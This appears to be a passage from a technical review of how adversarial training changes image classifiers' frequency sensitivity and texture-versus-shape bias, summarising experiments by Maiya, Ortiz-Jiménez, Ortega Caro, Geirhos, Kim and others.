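The flat spectrum for standard networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting noise also has a flat spectrum. A tiny change can make a standard network assign almost any noise image to almost any class, so the final image is still nearly all starting noise. The spectrum of the change alone would be more informative. The result for robust networks doesn't have this problem. The starting noise is a squared distance of about 256 from uniform grey, while in the most robust cases the search moved the image by a squared distance of about 600. A change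 that large can replace the noise, so the steeper spectrum does reflect what the network responds to.

Salvatore and colleagues use the same images to argue that non-robust features can't fully explain adversarial examples. Within one class, the images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks, while real photographs varied along about 10. They argue that if adversarial training only made a network ignore certain features, the set of images it accepts wouldn't shrink this much. The argument is suggestive, but a network that ignored evidence in most of the faint directions might show a similar drop. The standard network's figure also comes largely from the starting noise, which varies in every dimension.

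### What this means for the six predictions

The fifth prediction, that adversarial training suppresses the suspected features, has the most support here. Adversarially trained networks respond less to high-frequency waves and noise, and attackers have to use lower frequencies against them. The main exception is the result of Subramanian and colleagues, which limits the claim but doesn't overturn it, because it concerns noise on low-contrast photographs.

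However, the prediction is about features that help identify the class, and sensitivity to a frequency doesn't show that the network gets useful information from it. As Goh's mixtures illustrate, a network can respond to a fragile pattern that contains no information about the class. The heat maps would look the same if adversarial training only removed responses of this kind. The counterpart images are better evidence that the suppressed features are useful, and they suggest that these features lie in the middle frequencies.

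The heat maps don't test the first prediction, that non-robust features are smaller than the budget, because the waves are much larger than that. An attack confined to one frequency band is a better test. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks on vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images) succeeded at a budget of 8/255 whether they used only low frequencies, only high frequencies or all of them. But Krishnamachari and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-frequency attacks didn't easily fool standard ImageNet networks, so the result may depend on the network.

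Successful low-frequency attacks would count against the sixth prediction, that robust and non-robust features are separable, at least if frequency is supposed to separate them. The perturbation spectra also count against it because they have no gap between a robust band and a non-robust one. Adversarial training changes the slope of the spectrum but doesn't remove the low or high frequencies.

The fourth prediction, that standard training prefers non-robust features, gets little support. Adding a high-frequency wave increases a standard network's errors, but removing frequencies one at a time shows that the network still depends most on the lowest one. Spectra of this kind can't test the remaining predictions, which concern where features lie in the image and whether they identify the class on their own.

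### Whether a flat spectrum fits patches or dense mixtures

If the patch model's non-robust features are fine detail, a perturbation that targets them should have very little energy at low frequencies. But a flat spectrum has as much energy in a grating at 1 cycle as in one at 16. One could still defend the comparison on the grounds that most gratings in an image are fine, so most of the energy is at high frequencies, and that the damage in the band-swapping experiment was at middle and high frequencies.

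Adversarial training clearly changes the spectrum, which the patch model doesn't predict if we read it literally, with each feature as a single bright pixel. This reading does predict a flat spectrum, but the robust features are single pixels too, so the spectrum should stay flat after adversarial training.

Dense mixtures lead to a flat spectrum more naturally, and a short calculation shows why. If a perturbation contains every dictionary element M_i in the same amount c, with random signs s_i, its energy in a grating g of length 1 is on average

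average of (Σ c s_i ⟨g, M_i⟩)² = c² Σ ⟨g, M_i⟩² = c²,

where ⟨g, M_i⟩ measures the overlap between the grating and the element. The cross terms cancel because the signs are random. The last step holds because the elements are at right angles and there are as many of them as there are pixel values, so the squared overlaps add up to 1 for every grating.

The theory also gives a reason for the change after training. Once adversarial training has removed the mixtures, the best attack weakens the elements present in the image, so the perturbation should have roughly the same spectrum as the image. Yin and colleagues found this in their adversarially trained network.

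But this agreement depends on an unrealistic property of the data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse coding model, the elements have about the same average energy, so the unaltered inputs also have a nearly flat spectrum. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. Gradient descent adds each element in proportion to how strongly it varies with the label, so on photographs we would expect the mixture to contain more coarse elements and its spectrum to fall towards high frequencies. Batch normalisation, or training long enough to fit faint patterns, might offset this, but the theory doesn't include either.

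On balance, the flat spectrum fits dense mixtures somewhat better than it fits non-robust patches made of fine detail. The loss of resistance at the lowest frequencies favours the patch model, because if adversarial training makes a network rely on fewer, stronger features, a large disturbance to them should do more harm than before. Feature purification leaves the main features almost unchanged and only removes the mixtures around them, so it does not obviously explain why an adversarially trained network would do worse in fog.

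## Whether the data or the architecture sets the vulnerable frequencies

Most of the evidence linking standard networks' weakness to high frequencies comes from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If the patch model describes photographs in general, the non-robust features of other datasets should lie in much the same frequency band. The type of network should also matter little, because in the patch model the weakness comes from the data.

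### Attacks confined to chosen frequencies

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compares datasets using an attack restricted to chosen frequencies. The attack modifies projected gradient descent. At each step, it applies the cosine transform to the gradient, sets every frequency outside the chosen set to zero, and transforms the result back before changing the image. The paper numbers frequencies from 0 (coarsest) to 63 (finest) relative to the pixel grid, so the same number means seven times as many cycles per image in a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph as in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image.

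Maiya and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks at one frequency at a time, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, standard networks already responded most to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved accuracy under attack across the spectrum without changing the overall trend. They conclude that the usual account, in which adversarial training shifts a network from high to low frequencies, is an overgeneralisation from CIFAR-10.

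The ℓ∞ attack puts some energy outside its frequency band because its last step keeps only the sign of each pixel's change. This turns smooth stripes into hard-edged ones and moves about 19% of their energy to higher frequencies. The shift may make low-frequency attacks look stronger than they are, so it can't explain why high-frequency attacks did better on CIFAR-10. It could exaggerate the networks' vulnerability to low frequencies on ImageNet, but their gradients showed the same pattern under an ℓ2 attack, which doesn't need the sign step. The pattern also held for VGG-16, an older convolutional design.

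Maiya and colleagues also removed frequencies during training. They split the spectrum into four bands, randomly set a fixed share of one band to zero in the training images, and tested each network on unaltered images. With 90% of the lowest band missing, accuracy fell by only about 2% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. These results agree with those of the attacks, but the datasets also differ in difficulty. A network that only has to separate 10 classes probably needs less evidence of any kind than one that has to separate 1,000.

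### Adversarial training against one band

Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks per dataset, each against attacks at a single frequency, and then attacked every network at every frequency. The networks resisted attacks at the frequency they had trained on, including the lowest ones. Networks trained against middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range, while those trained against low frequencies had narrower protection. The sign operation may account for part of this, because it spreads the energy of the training attacks across frequencies. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that robust and non-robust features occupy separate bands, since training against attacks in one band should then protect a network only in that band.

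They then varied how much of the training perturbation was at low frequencies, using

δ = λ · (low-frequency step) + (1 − λ) · (high-frequency step).

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ made networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, except that robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose, then fell steeply, because large values of λ leave the network untrained against the high frequencies that matter for that dataset. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on which frequencies the training attack uses, and the best mix of frequencies differs by dataset.

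### The same constraint on three datasets

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They added a penalty to ordinary training that makes a network give similar scores to an image and its low-pass version:

loss = usual loss + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²,

where f(x) is the list of class scores. A similar term with a high-pass image can replace the penalty or be added to it. If high frequencies were the source of adversarial weakness in all images, the low-pass penalty should help everywhere.

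The low-pass penalty alone helped on only one of the three datasets, SVHN (images of house numbers), where the best version gave 41% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class selection from ImageNet, neither the low-pass nor the high-pass penalty alone gave any robustness. Using both penalties together gave up to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on the ImageNet selection, but only 30% on SVHN.

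Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to which frequencies hold the useful evidence in each dataset. An ordinary SVHN network loses accuracy slowly under low-pass filtering and quickly under high-pass filtering, and it is barely sensitive to high-frequency waves. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network uses evidence from the whole spectrum, so a penalty on only part of the spectrum leaves other weaknesses in place. They tested this explanation by also removing the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. Some of the penalised networks then became slightly robust, with up to 11% accuracy under attack. However, the comparison between datasets is flawed because each dataset had its own network architecture.

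They also tested whether attacks transfer between ordinary networks and networks trained on high-pass filtered images. Attacks made for the ordinary network reduced the high-pass networks' accuracy to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on the ImageNet selection, almost regardless of the filter's cutoff. Attacks made for a high-pass network succeeded less often against the ordinary network as the filter removed more of the low frequencies. So the ordinary networks used some of the same non-robust high-frequency features as the high-pass networks, but attacking those features alone was often not enough to change the ordinary networks' predictions.

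### Distance to the decision boundary

A more direct measurement is how far an image has to move in each frequency band before the network changes its answer. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, call this distance the margin. For a set S of permitted directions, it is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer:

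margin of x in S = min ‖δ‖₂ over all δ in S that change the answer.

They let S be a small block of neighbouring cosine frequencies and moved the block from the lowest frequencies to the highest. A small margin in a block means the network is fragile in that band. Because the blocks are all the same size, the larger number of gratings at high frequencies doesn't affect the result.

On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were similar across the spectrum. In the heat maps by Yin and colleagues, standard ImageNet networks made errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Those maps stop at 31 cycles per image, within the lowest 28% of the range measured here, so they need not contradict the ImageNet margins.

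| Dataset | Image width in pixels | Where standard convolutional networks are most fragile |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | Low frequencies (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues) |
| SVHN | 32 | Low frequencies (Bernhard and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | Similar at all frequencies (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues); high frequencies (Maiya and colleagues) |
| TinyImageNet | 64 | Low and middle frequencies (Maiya and colleagues) |
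| ImageNet | 224 | Low frequencies (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues); low and middle frequencies (Maiya and colleagues) |

Image size doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 differs from the other datasets. MNIST and SVHN images are about as small, but networks trained on them are fragile mainly at low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues also saw similar behaviour when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training. These results count against the idea that networks are fragile below about 16 cycles per image on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that CIFAR-10 looks different only because its images hold little finer detail. Maiya and colleagues don't identify what makes CIFAR-10 different.

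Standard ImageNet networks are hardest to fool with perturbations at the highest frequencies, which is a problem for the claim that non-robust features are fine detail. Li and Li's comparison with animal textures concerns ordinary photographs, and ImageNet images are closer to those than 32-pixel thumbnails are.

### Turning the spectrum around

A difference between datasets could still come from the network if, for example, the architecture suited one kind of image better. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by reversing the spectrum of every image. They took the cosine transform, swapped the low and high frequencies, and transformed back. The result looks like noise to a person, but the operation loses no information and preserves the distance between any two images. They trained the same architectures on the reversed images.

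The margins reversed too. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks were now fragile at high frequencies, where the exchange had put the coarse content. On CIFAR-10, the margins changed little after standard training because they were already nearly uniform. Adversarial training made them uneven, and these uneven margins also reversed on frequency-reversed images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that information in the data causes the margins.

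That is convincing evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't show that the architecture is irrelevant. They report that the new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones. The accuracy figures also point to some influence from the architecture:

| Dataset and network | Standard training: accuracy, original images | Standard training: accuracy, reversed images | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack, original images | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack, reversed images |
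|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% | 76.01% | 74.68% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% | 54.86% | 42.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% | 35.16% | Not reported |

A network with no built-in preference for certain frequencies should do equally well on both versions. For example, a fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, would be unaffected if it started from Gaussian random weights and trained by plain gradient descent. The convolutional networks lost two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, and their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 12 points. Some of this loss may come from training settings chosen for normal images.

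### Evidence that a network leaves unused

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that networks form decision boundaries only along directions that help separate the classes. To test this, they trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies filtered out. Its margins at high frequencies became large, and it still classified 89.67% of the original test images correctly. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. The figure was 46.99% for a ResNet-18 and 61.4% for a VGG-19, so even convolutional networks trained on the same images differ greatly in how much they depend on fine detail.

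However, a network may not use a frequency band even when it contains useful evidence. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST with the low frequencies removed still reached 98.71% accuracy, so the high frequencies of handwritten digits are highly predictive on their own. Yet an ordinary MNIST network has large margins at those frequencies and hardly uses them. In the patch model, a network trained in the standard way relies more on the weaker evidence if it is dense enough, whereas on MNIST it seems to rely more on the low-frequency evidence.

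In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the training perturbations always had most of their energy at low frequencies and hardly any at high ones, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. In Li and Li's explanation, a non-robust feature stops growing because the attack removes it from the training images. At first sight, that can't be happening here, because the attack barely changes the high frequencies.

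A small change may be enough, though. By the same rough 1/f² arithmetic as before, a perturbation of length 0.08 to a grey CIFAR-10 image could cancel a finest-octave feature that has a correlation of 0.49 with the label. The training attack had a budget of 1, so a component of that length would make up less than 1% of its energy. The low-frequency appearance of the training perturbations is therefore compatible with Li and Li's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

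### Why small filters might favour high frequencies

Other researchers have kept the data fixed and varied the network. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that high-frequency perturbations come partly from the small filters of convolutional networks. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, and the architecture affects which of them gradient descent finds. Earlier theoretical work on linear networks had shown that convolutional layers with filters as wide as the image bias training towards solutions that use few frequencies, but it didn't establish whether those frequencies are high or low.

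Practical networks use filters only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro and colleagues apply the Fourier uncertainty principle to these filters, which implies that a pattern confined to a small region of space must spread across the spectrum. The response of a filter three pixels wide has to change gradually with frequency, so it can't respond to a single coarse grating and ignore all others, as a filter as wide as the image can. Their Theorem 1 states that, in a linear convolutional network, concentrating each filter in space moves more of the whole network's sensitivity to high frequencies.

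The argument proves less than the theorem states. The uncertainty principle implies that a small filter can't respond only to a narrow band of frequencies, whether high or low, so it predicts a broad response, not specifically a high-frequency one. The proof outline also relies on an upper bound on the size of the combined filter, which can't show that energy at high frequencies must increase.

A stack of small filters can respond mainly to low frequencies. For example, the filter (¼, ½, ¼) averages neighbouring pixels. It passes nearly all of a grating with 1 cycle across a 32-pixel image, half of one with 8 cycles and none of one with 16. Three such filters in a row pass only an eighth of the 8-cycle grating. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such a stack.

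Ortega Caro and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by training four types of network on CIFAR-10. In a fully connected network, every unit sees the whole image. A full-width convolutional network shares its weights between positions but has filters as wide as the image. A locally connected network has small filters with different weights at every position, while an ordinary convolutional network has small filters with shared weights. Perturbations against the ordinary convolutional network had the most high-frequency energy, especially when the network had several layers. The bias toward high frequencies therefore seems to need both small filters and shared weights. In a separate test on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, smaller filters made networks more sensitive to high frequencies, and more layers strengthened the effect.

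### A hidden signal that only some networks find

Their most informative experiment hid an artificial class signal in CIFAR-10. They drew a random pattern for each class, confined it to a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that finds the signal can classify the images almost perfectly. Linear networks reach only about 41% on ordinary CIFAR-10, so any large improvement has to come from the signal. With three hidden layers, the linear networks scored as follows:

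| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.37% | 41.21% |
| Full-width convolutional | 100.0% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 100.0% | 94.17% | 98.47% |

Ortega Caro and colleagues adjusted the signal strengths to make each task as hard as possible, which left the high-frequency signal a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one. Comparing columns therefore can't show which frequencies a network prefers, but the rows within a column are comparable because every network received the same images.

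Like the patch model's non-robust feature, the hidden signal is faint and identifies the class by itself. But the theory considers only one simple network, whereas here one architecture learned the feature almost completely and two others learned essentially nothing. Depth mattered too, since the small-filter network reached only 53.60% on the high-frequency signal when it had one hidden layer.

Ortega Caro and colleagues also found that the effect has limits, since all the networks had similar perturbation spectra on MNIST. They attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in MNIST and conclude that the bias depends on an interaction between architecture and data. The interaction seems real, but their explanation for it is doubtful, given the network that reached 98.71% on high-pass MNIST. More likely, the coarse evidence in MNIST is so easy to learn that training never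 requires the rest.

The architecture affected which frequencies the ℓ∞ attack used, but the attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network tested.

These results are consistent with the reversal experiment. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the data, while Ortega Caro and colleagues did the opposite, and the vulnerable frequencies moved in both cases. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured gradients across several datasets and architectures, and also conclude that the dataset, the architecture and the training method all have an effect.

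### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers offer a further test, because they use almost no convolutions. They cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and combine information across all the patches. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. The perturbations against the transformers had more energy at low frequencies, and smaller patches shifted the energy to higher frequencies. The step that turns patches into numbers still uses the same weights for every patch, like a convolution. When they gave each patch position its own weights, the energy shifted to even lower frequencies.

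Chen and colleagues confirmed the contrast in 2025 with larger transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B). When they filtered out all but the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. Transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation was enough to reduce their accuracy. The pattern held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four kinds of attack. These networks differ in size as well as design, so the comparison is less controlled than the one between networks of equal accuracy.

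On TinyImageNet, Chen and colleagues traced the damage in convolutional networks to middle and high frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues found such networks most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies. The two experiments measure different things. Filtering an ordinary perturbation shows which parts of it matter, while confining the attack to a band from the start shows how much damage is possible there, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation budget into that band.

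The frequency band of an attack hardly matters for Qwen3-VL-2B, a recent vision-language model. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 79.00% of the time when limited to low frequencies, 82.25% when limited to high frequencies and 81.25% with no restriction. Each figure comes from 400 test questions, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

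*Same Answer, Different Representations* shows that low frequencies aren't safe for this model, since an attacker who can change only those frequencies still usually succeeds. But equal success at this budget doesn't show that the model is equally fragile in both bands. The attacks may be strong enough to succeed in almost any band, and random noise in either band already changed about half of the model's answers. Comparing the smallest successful budget in each band would be a better test.

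### The same frequency can help one image and hurt another

All these experiments average over many images, which can hide differences between them. *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2022) measures how much each frequency component contributes to an individual prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the components are the team and the network's score for the correct class is the winnings. Starting from an image reduced to its average brightness, Chen, Ren and Yan add the components back in a random order and record how much each one changes the score. A component's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders, which they estimate by sampling.

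At every frequency in CIFAR-10, at least 10% of the components were helpful, clearly raising the correct class's score, and at least 10% were harmful, clearly lowering it. The balance also differed between images. In an ImageNet photograph of a goldfish, the helpful components were mostly low frequencies, which carry the body of the fish, while in a photograph of a shark they were mostly high frequencies, which carry the outline. So a component's frequency alone does not show whether it supports the correct answer.

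On average, frequency still mattered for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In unaltered images, low frequencies contributed clearly and high frequencies contributed almost nothing. In attacked images, the high frequencies counted strongly against the correct class. After adversarial training, the average contribution of high frequencies was close to zero in both unaltered and attacked images. This could mean that the network ignores them or that their helpful and harmful effects cancel. Cancellation probably accounts for some of it, since helpful and harmful components exist at every frequency.

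Chen, Ren and Yan also found differences between classes. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they measured how strongly the top 30% of frequencies affected the standard network, in either direction. The stronger the effect, the lower the class's accuracy under attack after adversarial training, with a correlation of −0.88. Birds, cats, deer and dogs had strong high-frequency effects and low robustness, while cars, ships, trucks and horses had weak effects and high robustness. This may mean that adversarial training reduces accuracy more in classes that depend on fine detail. But there are only ten classes, and similarity between classes could also contribute to the pattern, since a cat is easier to mistake for a dog than for a truck whatever frequencies a network uses.

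Low-frequency attacks may work because low frequencies contain both helpful and harmful components. An attacker can weaken the components that support the correct class and strengthen those that count against it.

### What a data model would have to add

To account for these results, the patch model would need to specify where the evidence lies in the spectrum and how easily a given network can learn it, as well as how strong and dense each feature is. A simple linear example shows how these interact. Suppose the component of an image at frequency f has typical strength s_f and correlation c_f with the label, and the architecture learns that frequency at a relative speed g_f. After brief training from small weights, the network's weight on the component is roughly proportional to

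g_f · s_f · c_f.

The most damaging ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, so its energy at each frequency is proportional to the square of this product. In photographs, s_f falls as 1/f. If the evidence and the learning speed were the same at all frequencies, the energy would fall as 1/f² and the network would be most vulnerable at low frequencies, roughly as it is on ImageNet. A flat perturbation spectrum like CIFAR-10's requires g_f · c_f to grow with frequency, which can happen if the images hold more class evidence in their fine detail, the filters learn it faster, or both.

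In this example, reversing the spectrum moves s_f and c_f to the opposite end but leaves g_f in place. A network with no preference for any frequency would therefore have exactly mirrored margins, and any departure from a mirror image measures the architecture's contribution. Researchers could estimate that contribution by dividing the margin at each frequency of the original images by the margin at the mirrored frequency of the reversed ones. The estimate would be rough, since real networks are not linear and train for much longer. Longer training would also favour faint, fine patterns, because the best linear weights for independent components are proportional to c_f / s_f.

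Small filters can also be added to Li and Li's own growth rule, in which a feature of strength α contributes α³. Suppose a coarse feature covers n filter widths and looks much the same in each, so that each filter position holds a piece of strength α/√n. The pieces together contribute

n · (α/√n)³ = α³/√n,

while a fine feature that fits inside one filter keeps its full contribution. With n = 4, the comparison of 8 against 15 in Li and Li's simulation becomes 4 against 15, which favours the non-robust feature even more. This applies only to the first layer, because later layers can reassemble the pieces. But it gives the theory a way to produce different vulnerable frequencies from the same images.

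The theoretical data model would need another change to account for the Shapley results. A fixed grating is a poor choice of feature because its contribution reverses when an object moves by half a cycle. If objects appeared at random positions, no single grating would correlate with the label on average, apart from the overall brightness. Class evidence therefore has to lie in local patterns that a network can recognise wherever they occur, and each such pattern covers a range of frequencies. The patch format already allows patterns to move between patches, but the patterns would also need a specified frequency content, which could then differ between classes such as goldfish and shark and between datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

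## Texture and shape in standard and adversarially trained networks

Surface texture is the other candidate for the non-robust features. Experiments on frequency can't test it, because a texture can be coarse or fine. If non-robust features are textures, a standard network should classify an object by its texture even when its shape indicates another class, and an adversarially trained network should do so less. Most of the evidence on both predictions comes from a single test.

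### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, elephant, car and bottle. An animal's texture was its skin or fur. For the many manufactured objects with no distinctive surface, they used pictures of many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four standard ImageNet networks all recognised.

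A style-transfer algorithm then merged an object picture with a texture picture. The algorithm compares pictures by the responses they produce in a recognition network. The merged image has to match the object picture's responses at each position, but it only has to match the overall statistics of the texture picture's responses, such as which filters tend to respond together. One merged image shows a cat covered in elephant skin. Of the 1,280 merged images, 1,200 combine two different categories.

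The test ignores answers that match neither category and scores the rest as

shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and had a shape score of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore shape and report the texture, but these participants still gave many shape answers.

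If texture is a non-robust feature, this is good support for the fourth prediction, that standard training prefers such features. The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for telling classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape score of 81%.

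Local patterns are also predictive on their own, as the third prediction requires. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 10.0% for a BagNet trained and tested on the repainted images.

### How adversarially trained networks score

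Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested three pairs of networks on the cue-conflict images. Each pair had one standard network and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Network | Shape score, standard training | Shape score, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.39% | 65.32% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.08% | 65.56% |
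| ResNet-50 | 22.20% | 70.36% |

The standard AlexNet scored 16 points lower here than in the original test, which used a different set of trained weights. Given a difference that large, small gaps between networks may not be meaningful, but the effect of adversarial training is far larger.

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, by Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, compares ℓ2 with ℓ∞ training and includes transformers. It reports the percentage of all cue-conflict images on which the network gave the shape answer, so its figures are lower than shape scores.

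| Network | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 ε = 3 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.61% | 44.30% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.42% | 43.98% | 43.05% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.28% | 43.28% | 44.92% |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 25.55% | Not tested | 46.80% |

The choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ makes little difference in this test, and the transformer shifts in the same direction as the convolutional networks. Two larger adversarially trained transformers reached 47.27% and 48.83%, while people gave the shape answer for 77.55% of the images.

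Adversarial training changes both the shape and texture counts in the ratio. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen report that each of their six networks gave between 669 and 877 answers that matched either the shape or the texture. With totals in that range, the ResNet-50's shape answers must have risen from at most 195 to at least 470, and its texture answers must have fallen from at least 520 to at most 260.

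A network may give more shape answers on these images because it got better at recognising shapes, or only because it became less sensitive to texture, which weakens the competing evidence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need images in which the two cues don't compete.

### Damaging texture or shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on images in which they had damaged one kind of evidence at a time. They took ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, either in the standard way or adversarially. They also stopped training one standard network early, so that its accuracy on unaltered images (69.04%) was close to that of a network trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (66.41%). The table gives each network's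 accuracy on damaged versions of the images it had originally classified correctly.

| Test images | Standard | Standard, stopped early | Adversarial, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures replaced by a painting's style | 16.83% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| Pixel values pushed almost to pure black or white | 20.03% | 23.08% | 51.91% |
| Cut into 2 × 2 pieces and shuffled | 84.76% | 75.59% | 58.13% |
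| Cut into 4 × 4 pieces and shuffled | 51.50% | 33.41% | 20.14% |

The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard one on images with damaged textures and less accurate on images with a damaged layout. The network whose training was stopped early shows that lower accuracy alone doesn't produce this pattern. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy on repainted images by a larger amount, from 7.25% to 18.81%.

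However, more robust networks do not always gain more on repainted images. On Caltech-256, a network trained at 1/255 scored 22.07%, more than the network trained at 8/255, although its accuracy under an 8/255 attack was 1.70%, compared with 31.16% for the other network. The black-and-white result may also be due to contrast. Pushing pixels towards black or white removes soft texture but increases contrast, and adversarially trained networks are unusually poor at low-contrast images. When Zhang and Zhu pushed the pixels towards grey instead, all the networks lost similar amounts of accuracy.

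Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech images by frequency. The standard network kept 15.8% of its correct answers on low-pass images and 16.5% on high-pass ones, while the adversarially trained network kept 71.1% on low-pass images and 3.6% on high-pass ones. They take this as further evidence for a shift from texture to shape, reasoning that textures are often high-frequency and shapes are more like low-frequency information.

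A high shape score doesn't imply a preference for low frequencies. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images had a shape score of 81%, but it was more vulnerable to blurring than a standard network. They suggest that it relied on sharp edges and that the paintings added too much high-frequency detail to its training images. Two ways of raising the shape score therefore have opposite effects on a network's tolerance of blur.

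### What the ratio hides

The shape score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right. Its shape score is 80%, the same as for a network that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right. The score can therefore rise when a network gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes.

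They also found that the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. People asked to name both the shape and the texture got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. With all the ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. Restricting the answers to the test's 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. By these figures, the shape score leaves out about half of the answers because they match neither the shape nor the texture, and many of the answers it counts appear only when the restriction excludes the network's top-ranked class.

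Kim and colleagues built a replacement that measures the cues separately. They chose ten ImageNet categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral, and collected 300 pictures of each. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from the inside of an object. A network's sensitivity to a cue is

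sensitivity = average of 1/r,

where r is the rank of the correct class among all the classes the network can choose. First place counts as 1, second place as 0.5 and hundredth place as 0.01. The measure behaves sensibly on the 9 × 9 BagNet, which can't see shapes larger than a patch. It scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

Kim and colleagues applied both tests to ResNet-50 networks trained with different ℓ2 budgets:

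| Training | Shape score, cue-conflict test | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.507 | 0.548 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.570 | 0.531 |
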